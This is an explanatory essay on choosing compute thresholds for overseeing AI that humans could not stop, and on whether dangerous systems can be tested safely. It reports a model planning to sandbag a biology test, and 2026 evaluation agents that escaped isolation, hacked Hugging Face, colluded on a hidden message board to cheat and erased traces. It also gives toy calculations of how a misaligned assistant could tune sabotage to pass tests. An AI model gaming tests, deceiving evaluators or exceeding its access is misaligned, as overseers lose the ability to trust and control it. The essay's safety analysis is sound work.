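# How to find out what makes an AI system dangerous without building dangerous systems

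## The question and the terms it uses

Capacity oversight criteria are conditions for placing an AI developer under outside supervision because it might be able to build a system that humanity could not stop. One such condition could be having a given amount of computing power. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed the search for these criteria as the 26th of 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI.

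Critch and Krueger model their proposal on ordinary business regulation. In the United States, various farming rules apply only to farms above some threshold of production, land area, service connections or fuel storage, which keeps the regulator's effort roughly in line with the impact a business could have. Critch and Krueger suggest similar thresholds for data, communication bandwidth or processing power. A developer above the threshold would have to register and submit to audits, which would give outsiders some view of a system that is otherwise the company's private property. They take no side in the general debate over regulation and innovation. They claim only that the ability to build and deploy an unstoppable system is clearly enough to justify oversight, and they hope that countries could agree on limits based on that ability.

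A regulator can't safely decide where to put such a threshold by building many systems with different amounts of computing power and data and seeing which of them nobody can stop. The first unstoppable system could well cause the disaster that the threshold exists to prevent. The question in Direction 26 is therefore how to determine which capacities are necessary or sufficient for building such systems without taking the risk of building lots of them to experiment on. Critch and Krueger answer briefly that researchers will probably have to combine theoretical and empirical work, and make both quantitative and qualitative assessments.

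### Prepotent AI

"Unstoppable" needs a definition before anyone can look for its causes. Critch and Krueger use the word *prepotent*, an uncommon English adjective for something very powerful, and they define a prepotent AI system or technology by what its deployment would do to the Earth. Two clauses have to hold together:

- Its effects would be at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the planet so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
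- No group of humans existing at the time could stop or reverse those effects, even if every person in the group suddenly agreed to try. Changing the character of the effects does not count as stopping them.

A technology can easily satisfy the impact clause and fail the unstoppability clause. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch imagined a robot that sells solar panels door to door, so cheaply that the world more or less stops needing fossil fuels and relations between states shift. People could end this transformation by agreeing not to answer the door. Critch thought humanity could probably give up electricity too if everyone wanted to, but with great difficulty. He named that kind of entanglement, which doesn't require a machine to fight back, as a major way an AI technology might become unstoppable.

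Prepotence is related to two earlier terms. *Transformative AI*, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy introduced, corresponds roughly to the impact clause of the definition alone. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it, means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger intend prepotence to be a weaker property than superintelligence, or even human-level AI, because a system could lack many human skills and still be impossible to stop. They describe three kinds of capability, any of which might be enough to make a system prepotent.

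One such capability is technological autonomy, with which a system would outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new and independent research. It might build a prepotent successor, or it might expand its own operations until humans could do no more to resist them than other animals can do to resist human industry. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagined small factories that build more factories, invent their own materials and eventually acquire weapons to protect themselves.

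Replication speed is another route to prepotence. A system that copied itself and consumed the Earth's resources faster than civilisation could respond would be prepotent, even if its other abilities were limited. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can destroy a large organism as a side effect of copying itself. The virus only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. Critch said he found this route less plausible than technological autonomy, though he did not hold the view strongly.

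The remaining route is social manipulation, which the report calls "social acumen". A system might persuade nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch gives the example of a machine politician that wins office, brokers deals between countries, and uses threats and offers to break up every attempt to organise against it. In this case, humans might always have the physical means to stop the system but never agree for long enough to use them.

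A prepotent system need not be harmful. Critch allowed that one might build infrastructure for everyone's health and education, and he and Krueger call a prepotent system *misaligned* only if the human species could not survive it. But they argue for detecting prepotence itself, because a system that unstoppably changes the planet will probably make it uninhabitable for humans unless its makers have taken great care. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, air, water and food, and most possible states of the Earth fall outside that range.

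The definition also makes prepotence awkward to measure, because it describes a relation between a system and the people around it. A conflict could destroy so much of humanity's resources, or of its ability to coordinate, that a system already in use becomes unsurvivable without any change to its software. Critch and Krueger include this case in their catalogue of risks. The computing power sufficient for a prepotent system would therefore fall if humans grew weaker, and presumably rise if they built better defences.

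### Capacity and capability

A *capacity* is a resource a developer has for building AI systems, such as computing power, data, algorithms or staff. A *capability* is something an AI system can do. Direction 26 concerns capacities, but most of the testing that companies and government institutes have done since 2020 measures capabilities. They do this through *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm. The two words are easy to mix up, and Critch and Krueger switch from "capacities" to "capabilities" within a single sentence, in a warning about who might use published findings.

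The difference matters mostly for timing. A regulator can count a company's chips before the company trains anything, but nobody can test a capability until a system exists, and by then the developer may already have taken the risky step. However, to judge from chips whether a system will be prepotent, a regulator has to predict what system the developer will make, what it will be able to do, and whether humanity could stop it. An evaluator with a finished system at least doesn't have to predict what the developer will make.

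A developer's capacities also include whatever others have released publicly. Critch and Krueger imagine that Group A runs a powerful system for managing machine-learning development online. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent, though neither group intended this. An auditor who inspected Group A a week earlier would have correctly found that something necessary was missing. Critch and Krueger call the build-up of such combinable parts "AI pollution". Because of it, an audit of a developer's capacities can go out of date even if the developer does nothing.

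### Necessary and sufficient capacities

Critch and Krueger want research of this kind to help society sort computing activities into four classes:

1. activities that everyone should consider obviously safe;
2. activities for which developers should take safety precautions of their own;
3. activities that should require regulatory oversight by a third party;
4. activities that nobody should permit under any conditions, such as developing a misaligned prepotent system.

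They do not say which kind of knowledge each boundary needs, but most of the answer follows from the definitions. To set the edge of the obviously safe class, regulators need to know of a *necessary capacity*, one without which nobody can build a prepotent system. Regulators can leave alone any group that lacks it, at least where prepotence is the concern. To decide where third-party oversight begins, regulators need to know of a *sufficient capacity*, or more realistically a sufficient set of capacities, because a group that has everything it needs to build a prepotent system might do so on purpose or by accident. Self-applied precautions suit the developers in between, who have every capacity known to be necessary but no set known to be sufficient. A prohibition also requires knowledge of sufficient capacities, as well as a judgement about alignment, which regulators cannot make from a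 list of resources alone.

If regulators wrongly believe that some set of capacities is sufficient to make a system dangerous, a harmless project pays for unnecessary audits, whereas if they wrongly believe that some capacity is necessary, a dangerous project goes ahead without oversight. Getting claims of necessity right therefore matters more, but experiments support these claims least.

Suppose a developer trains a system with 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic operations), and testers correctly find it harmless. The developer has learned that this much compute was not enough to produce a prepotent system with these algorithms, data and staff. The result does not show that every prepotent system needs more than 10^26 FLOP.

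Let *C*(*m*) be the smallest amount of training compute that yields a prepotent system when developers use methods *m*, and assume that extra compute never makes a system weaker. The harmless result shows that *C*(*m*) is greater than 10^26 FLOP for one particular *m*. But the necessary amount of compute is the minimum of *C*(*m*) over all the methods that anyone could use, and that minimum could be below 10^26. Suppose the developer's methods require 10^27 FLOP. If a rival finds methods a hundred times as efficient, the rival needs 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what the harmless system used. A regulator who had declared everything below 10^26 FLOP obviously safe would have allowed the rival's prepotent system.

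The same difficulty turns up whichever claim a researcher tries to settle by direct experiment:

- To refute the claim that certain capacities, used in a certain way, are sufficient, a researcher can build a system from them and find it harmless.
- To confirm that they are sufficient, the researcher has to build a prepotent system.
- To refute the claim that a capacity is necessary, the researcher has to build a prepotent system without it.
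- To confirm that a capacity is necessary, no number of experiments is enough, since the claim covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

Researchers who want to stay safe can only refute claims that certain conditions are sufficient to make a system dangerous, so their experiments yield mostly negative results. An engineer can estimate a rope's breaking load by loading several ropes until some snap, because the answer lies between the heaviest load that held and the lightest that did not. AI researchers would have only the equivalent of the loads that held. They can keep raising the compute, and each harmless system raises the known lower bound a little for the methods they tried, but they still can't tell how far away the boundary is. Even the negative results depend on the testers being right that a system is harmless, and Critch and Krueger list unrecognised prepotence as a separate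 risk.

### Combining theory with experiment

Theory can be used to study systems that are too dangerous to experiment on. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is an example. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four kinds of estimate, based on the brain's mechanisms, on regions whose function artificial systems can already approximate, on the brain's energy budget together with the physical limits on computation, and on the traffic of signals inside the brain. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He reached these figures without building an artificial brain, though he asks readers not to put much weight on them and reports no consensus among neuroscientists.

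Carlsmith estimates how much computing power is enough, and he remarks that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is strictly required. His methods do not directly reveal the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. The 10^26 example faces the same obstacle, since the minimum depends on all possible methods, including ones nobody has seen.

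The estimate is also far from usable as an oversight criterion. It gives a rate for running a system, while training one takes far more computation in total. Carlsmith cites figures for an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. His 10^15 FLOP per second is enough only for someone who has the right software, which may be very hard to create, so computing power is at best one of a set of conditions that are sufficient together. Matching one human brain also doesn't make a system impossible for humanity to stop.

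Critch and Krueger name the two pairs of approaches but don't arrange them in a grid. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Quantitative | Qualitative |
|---|---|---|
| **Theoretical** | Calculate how many operations per second would be enough to match a human brain | Argue from the case of viruses that something can overwhelm its host without being generally intelligent |
| **Empirical** | Measure how extra processing speed and memory change a program's results in games | Examine publicly available algorithms and hardware, and judge whether someone could combine them into something dangerous |

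The virus argument is useful even though it is not quantitative. If it is sound, general intelligence is not necessary for prepotence, so a developer cannot class a project as obviously safe merely because the system is narrow. A direct experiment could have established this only by producing the narrow, unstoppable system. The game measurements are precise and safe to make, but they describe weak programs in well-defined settings. Critch and Krueger hope that researchers will eventually develop them into a theory that predicts which of two systems would dominate without running a contest between them.

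One proposed answer to AI pollution is to examine public algorithms and hardware. An online commenter questioned how realistic predictions from such an examination would be, asking whether a person would basically need to know how to build a dangerous system to judge the potential for one well.

The reader seems to be largely right about sufficient capacities. A complete list of what is enough to build a prepotent system, with an account of how the pieces fit together, is close to a recipe, and Critch and Krueger advise some discretion in distributing findings. Partial lists reveal less. For example, Carlsmith could estimate how much hardware is enough without specifying any of the software.

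The objection is weaker against necessary capacities. A physicist can calculate the minimum energy needed to put a kilogram into orbit without knowing how to build a rocket. Regulators could use a similar lower bound on computing power, valid for every possible method, to identify developers they can safely ignore, and a would-be builder would learn very little from it. Nobody has such a bound for prepotent AI, and Carlsmith's remark about what is easier to show suggests that it would be the harder result to get.

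## Whether a dangerous system can be tested safely and informatively

Researchers who build only harmless systems still need a way to know that the systems are harmless. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that tests are unlikely to show this for *long-term planning agents*, algorithms that produce plans and prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long time. According to the article's press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), safety testing of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative". Cohen and his colleagues did not believe any system existing in 2024 threatened humanity's survival, and they thought it very difficult to predict when one could.

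Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

- People can see whether a system would escape their control only when it has both the ability and the opportunity.
- If testers give a capable system a real opportunity, it may take it, and then the harm is real too.
- If testers withhold the opportunity, or test a weaker system instead, they don't learn what the capable one would do with a real chance.
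- Testers can fake an opportunity, but a sufficiently capable system may recognise the fake and behave well until someone deploys it.

Cohen explained the problem with testing agents in a fake environment in a 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast. Testers might let an agent believe that it is acting in the real world, watch it try to escape, and shut it down. He expected this to work for a while. But an agent that notices the trick, and knows that only agents that pass get used, has a reason to pretend to be safe. He imagined that researchers could spend years publishing hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the most advanced agents of the day, and that none of this would be relevant to the first agent that can tell it is in a test.

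People worried about how to test dangerous systems before anyone had them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers testing a proposed agent inside a simulation, and notes that the agent's own model of the world might reveal the simulation's purpose. In the procedure it describes, humans look at the simulation only after it has finished, when they can no longer help the agent. The testers are still a weak point, because they may have their own interests in what the agent would do, even if it doesn't offer them a bribe.

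### Why an agent might pretend

The argument works only if there is some reason to expect a capable agent to want to escape. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) offered a reason that applies to agents that learn their goal from feedback. The standard example is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

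*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular version of the argument published in The Conversation, describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera shows the number to the agent, which receives it as its reward. Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell from past experience which of the two it should maximise. If it can find out with little effort, it will. It puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and the reward matches the number on the paper.

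From then on, the agent works to control what the camera sees. People who might remove the paper threaten the agent's reward, as do asteroids and anything else that could damage the camera. The agent can always reduce these risks a little further by using more energy, so it competes with humans for all available energy.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Cohen described in the podcast interview. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its feedback could benefit it. Experimenting with its feedback must not set it back much, and there must be some way for it to take over. Cohen claimed only that agents meeting these conditions would probably be catastrophic, not that developers were likely to build them. He thought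 the chatbots of 2024 got most of their strength from imitating human text, with fairly weak reinforcement learning on top.

Some designs avoid the conclusion by breaking one of its assumptions or removing the incentive. Cohen proposed putting an agent and a human operator in a sealed room, with the agent designed to maximize only the reward it earns before the door opens. Events outside the room can't raise that reward, so the agent has no reason to influence them. He admitted that such an agent would be inconvenient for business. The 2022 paper covers other approaches, including human imitation and risk aversion, and raises concerns about each.

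A system can also come to behave differently under test without maximising reward or planning anything. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from replicating fast, so they checked the replication rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except the tests, without needing to know what a test was. Developers who keep retraining a model until it passes may be applying similar selection.

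By 2026, experimenters commonly had to deal with models recognising that they were being tested. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes that frontier models can reason about being evaluated and can behave differently when they do. The researchers made the tasks look like routine work and recorded any mention of a test in the model's visible reasoning, a method that detects awareness only when the model puts it into words.

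### Measuring ability without measuring intent

Cohen and his co-authors are mostly concerned with what a system would do, whereas Critch and Krueger ask what it could do, since they define prepotence by whether people could stop the system. Evaluators can often measure ability by openly asking the system to perform the dangerous task, or one component of it, on a target they own. They don't need to tempt the system or deceive it about its situation, so a large part of dangerous capability evaluation seems to avoid the dilemma.

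A capability test is informative only if the system does its best. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce some of the reasoning that Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, wrote during a biology test. The documentation said that a high score would prevent deployment. The model worked out the correct answers and planned to submit some wrong ones to stay below the 50 per cent limit. Then it reconsidered, guessed that the real test might be of its honesty, and gave the correct answers. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. They could read the plan in this case, but a system that knew its reasoning was being read might not have written it down.

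Evaluators therefore learn more from success on an ability test than from failure. If a system completes a task, it can do the task, whatever its motives. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have held back, or the evaluators may have done too little to bring out its best performance, a problem known as poor *elicitation*. Kovařík and colleagues similarly argue that tests of a strategic system can still establish a lower bound on its capability, but not an upper bound.

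This is a problem for regulators, who need upper bounds on what a system can do before they can leave a project alone. In the extreme case, which Critch and Krueger call unrecognised prepotence, a developer could accidentally deploy an unstoppable system because it had concealed an ability or because nobody had thought to test for it.

Even accurate results on every component of prepotence would not settle whether a system is prepotent, because the only complete test is an actual contest between the system and humanity. Testing prepotence as a whole is therefore dangerous. Evaluators can safely measure the components, but someone then has to argue from those measurements to a conclusion about the whole.

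### How much a clean record is worth

A test that leaves some doubt about whether a system is dangerous can still be informative, because it can raise or lower the probability of danger. Kovařík and colleagues use a small model to calculate how much that probability changes.

A company has built a coding assistant and will run 1,000 tests on it. If the assistant passes them all, the company will use it for 10,000 tasks. The assistant fails a test if it deliberately writes insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, meaning here that it would prefer to write insecure code once deployed.

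Suppose a misaligned assistant sabotages a random 1 per cent of its tasks, whatever the circumstances. Its chance of getting through a test of 1,000 tasks without sabotaging any is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that an assistant is not misaligned in this way.

Now let the assistant choose its own rate of sabotage, *p*, but make the tests so realistic that it can't tell them from real use. It gets one point for each task it sabotages after deployment, and nothing for honest work or for staying on the shelf. Its expected score is

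(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1/1001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it sabotages about ten of the 10,000 tasks. So the tests have a good chance of catching it, and they also hold down the damage if they don't. If the assistant valued an honest task even a hundredth as much as a sabotaged one, its best rate would be zero: it would behave itself in tests and in use alike, to avoid losing the deployment.

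Ten insecure programs are bad but survivable. A system that wants to escape human control may need to succeed only once, and the example can be changed to fit this. Give the assistant one point if it sabotages at least one task after deployment, and no more for further sabotage. Its expected score becomes

(1 − *p*)^1000 × [1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000],

and the best rate falls to about one task in 4,200. At that rate the assistant passes the tests 79 per cent of the time, and having passed, it has a 91 per cent chance of getting its one success.

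If the assistant recognises every test, it simply passes.

| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance that it passes 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1 per cent of tasks regardless | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Can't recognise tests, wants as many successes as possible | 37% | 27% |
| Can't recognise tests, needs one success | 79% | 44% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% |

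The company sees the same 1,000 clean results in every row. What it may conclude from them depends on what it assumes about the assistant's aims and awareness, and it cannot get that assumption from the results. Partial tests do shift probabilities, but for a system that needs to succeed only once, even perfectly realistic tests shift them disappointingly little.

More tests don't always help, either. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes notices a clue that could appear only in a test, or only in real use. If real use often contains such clues, the assistant can pass any number of tests by behaving well until it sees one. If tests contain clues and real use seldom does, the assistant does better to misbehave when it notices nothing unusual, so it may get caught in a test.

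A real chance to escape human control permanently seems to be the worst kind of clue that a system is not being tested, since no responsible tester could provide one. Developers can try to make tests resemble deployment, but the model suggests that they should also make deployment resemble the tests, for example by limiting the inputs a deployed system receives. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating these toy models as descriptions of reality. A real assistant might also do harm that no evaluator notices, in which case realistic tests would not help.

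### Experiments that did harm in 2026

Until recently, the danger of testing was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

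The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for internal services. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own evaluation until 20 July, and made its part public the next day.

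OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, after six days on OpenAI's premises. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and the investigators did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security breach. One reader on LessWrong complained about these terms and wanted the kind of access that the US transport safety board has when it investigates accidents.

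The incident is a small example of the dilemma. OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. According to a section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the testers removed the relevant protection to make the test more informative.

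A dangerous test can apparently reveal little about what it was meant to measure and a lot about something else. Within four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, so a high score would no longer have shown that they could do the tasks. But OpenAI learned a good deal about how its agents cooperate and how far they will go, which the evaluation wasn't designed to measure.

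The evidence on pretending is mixed. The agents knew that they were in an evaluation and reasoned at length about how its scorer worked, but they still attacked a real company during the test. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn enough about the scorer to trick it or tamper with it. Some agents tried to remove signs of cheating from their records, though they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

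This is somewhat like the agent that covers the camera, since both target the measurement instead of the thing measured. But OpenAI's explanation does not require an agent with long-term plans. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and OpenAI thinks that training may have reinforced their habit of probing the limits of their environment. The tampering was also pointless, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make.

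On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. Testers can therefore give a model a real opportunity to cause harm while believing they have withheld it. Treating the problem as a choice between a dangerous test and an uninformative one leaves out this possibility.

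Testing does not inevitably cause such harm. In August, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

None of these systems was prepotent. OpenAI ended the evaluation runs and quarantined the research model, and the attack stopped. The cases show that developers can lose control of an experiment for days without noticing and that outsiders can be harmed, but they don't establish that a more capable system would try to take over, or that people would fail to stop it if it did.

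### Whether weaker systems give enough warning

An optimist can find the July incident somewhat reassuring, because abilities mostly grow in steps. Misbehaviour ought therefore to appear first in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and people can correct it before the stakes rise. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, agreed that it was a major warning shot but thought it might be the last.

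OpenAI had earlier warnings but made little use of them. An agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month an internal team observed such messages and some disallowed internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. They made some fixes and the evaluations resumed. Within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Gradual progress can provide warnings, but someone who understands them has to be able to stop the experiment.

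Yudkowsky and Soares raise a deeper objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), one that would apply even to a perfectly attentive company. They argue that lessons from systems too weak to defeat humanity may not apply to the first system that could, and that humanity would not get to learn from a failure with that system.

How serious this problem is depends on why systems misbehave. If a system picks up cheating as a habit during training, the habit should show up in weak systems as well as strong ones, whether or not cheating could win them control, so researchers can study it early. But if a system misbehaves only when it calculates that it would get away with it, weak systems would behave well because they are too weak to succeed, and misbehavior would begin with the first system strong enough to win control.

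The July agents look much more like the first case. They broke rules during a test without improving their score, and they left a lot of evidence. This gives some reason to think that at least one source of danger can be noticed early. It gives little reason to doubt that the other source is real, because a system waiting for a better chance would have left nothing for the investigators to find. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. Developers can learn more about strong systems from the bad behaviour of weak ones, and they now have plenty of examples.

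Kovařík and colleagues take seriously the view that testing will stop working on superintelligent systems and that research on better tests therefore creates a false sense of safety, but they think the evidence for this is far from conclusive. More capable AI should help evaluators write realistic tests and help the tested systems recognize those tests, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

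Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, tries to turn gradual progress into a rule. In the rule's simplest form, a regulator who knows that any sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions by an agent has very low risk may let the agent take *T* actions without human involvement. Each extension adds only one action, so it should add little danger. One advantage is that regulators can apply the rule by counting actions, without observing the state of the world.

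In July, agents on the message board continued one another's work, so a limit on each agent's actions would not have limited what they did together. A regulator would have to count actions across the whole group, including agents connected without authorisation. The rule also assumes that danger grows smoothly with the number of actions, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

### Decisions before the system exists

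Cohen, Kolt and their co-authors concluded from the failure of testing that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen said in the podcast interview that regulators could relax the ban once scientists found a way to make such agents safe.

The proposal raises Critch and Krueger's question, because a regulator enforcing the ban has to recognise a sufficiently capable agent before anyone builds it. People who think testing cannot work therefore have the greatest need for the indirect methods. Cohen suggested listing the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control and estimating the resources and training needed to produce them. He called training compute a crude measure, and when he gave an example of a safe limit, he wavered between 10^20-something and 10^30-something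 FLOP. He also accepted that the ban would stop some harmless projects.

The changes developers made after July mostly concerned containment. OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. It also delayed some training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for deployment. METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. OpenAI had reported the July incident to the European Union's AI Office and to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which also cites doubts about whether US state laws could handle such events.

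Better containment makes dangerous tests safer, at least for systems it can hold, but it does not address concealment. Incident reports come after the fact, which is acceptable for a break-in at Hugging Face but useless for a system that nobody can stop.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, proposing that safety cases precede frontier training runs. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm, and developers have usually based these arguments on tests of a finished model. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the argument has to rest on calculation and on what developers have already learned from smaller systems.

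## Calculating a hazard before the experiment

Physicists have relied on arguments of this kind since the 1940s, when they first planned experiments that might do irreversible damage. Their record is good but not perfect, and anyone who wants to judge an AI system before building it can learn at least as much from their mistakes as from their successes.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei began to fuse. The energy from fusion might then ignite the surrounding air, and the fire could spread over the whole planet. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this the ultimate catastrophe. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the risk.

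Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report written a year after the first atomic bombs exploded. They compared the energy fusion would release in a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose. Most of the loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the air. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

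Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that the nuclei reacted about as often as their size would allow, that every reaction released a lot of energy, and that this energy stayed where it would do most to keep the reaction going. Energy losses still exceeded gains. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around a hundred billion degrees losses were less than three times gains. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such heat, and in such a large volume of hot air the escaping radiation would take extra energy from the electrons, which would increase the losses.

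They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they admitted that their argument was complicated and had little experimental evidence behind it, and they recommended more work.

The calculation is reassuring mainly because it is a bound. The physicists didn't have to know how fast nitrogen reacts, only that even an unrealistically high rate would be too slow. The result holds at any air temperature, so it covers bomb designs nobody had thought of in 1946. Regulators still have no such bound on the computing power a prepotent system needs.

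### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008).

The designers had left out the reactions of lithium-7, a material in the bomb, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. The designers understood the nuclear theory, so Ord and colleagues class the error as a failure of the model, meaning the way the designers applied the theory to this bomb. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

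The Castle Bravo designers were trying to get the yield right, and they added up only the sources of energy they had thought of, so a single missing reaction could ruin their prediction. The 1946 calculation is less exposed to this mistake because the physicists assumed that nitrogen was about as reactive as its size would allow, which covered nitrogen reactions they had not identified. They could still have missed a different fuel. They checked hydrogen separately because an explosion over the sea would raise clouds of steam.

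AI developers who predict what a system will do are mostly in the same situation as the bomb designers. OpenAI's evaluators made a comparable omission before the Hugging Face attack, when they planned for agents that worked in isolation.

### Colliders and flawed arguments

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, some people feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth. They worried that a collision might produce a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. They also worried that it might shift empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble of altered space that would expand at the speed of light.

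The standard reply is that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can reach, without destroying them. But debris from a cosmic ray flies off at high speed, while a collider's head-on collisions can leave debris nearly at rest, with more time to do harm. In 1999, Dar and colleagues accounted for this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Galactic magnetic fields would slow any strange matter from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb it and explode. The number of exploding stars that astronomers see therefore sets an upper limit on how often the collisions can produce dangerous strange matter. For RHIC, Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

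RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that Earth's survival showed such disasters to be rare. Observers can only exist on a planet that has survived, so they would find that Earth had survived whether disasters were rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone can tell, the flaw had not concealed a real danger, but the people running the collider could not have known that.

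Ord and colleagues use this history to argue that a calculated risk is never the whole risk. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster gives the probability *if the argument is sound*. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10^-9. The report looks solid, and we give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. We also think disaster is unlikely even if it does, again one in a thousand. Then

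P(disaster) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6.

The risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the report's figure had been 10^-12, the risk would be almost the same.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. The RHIC argument had about thirty steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error.

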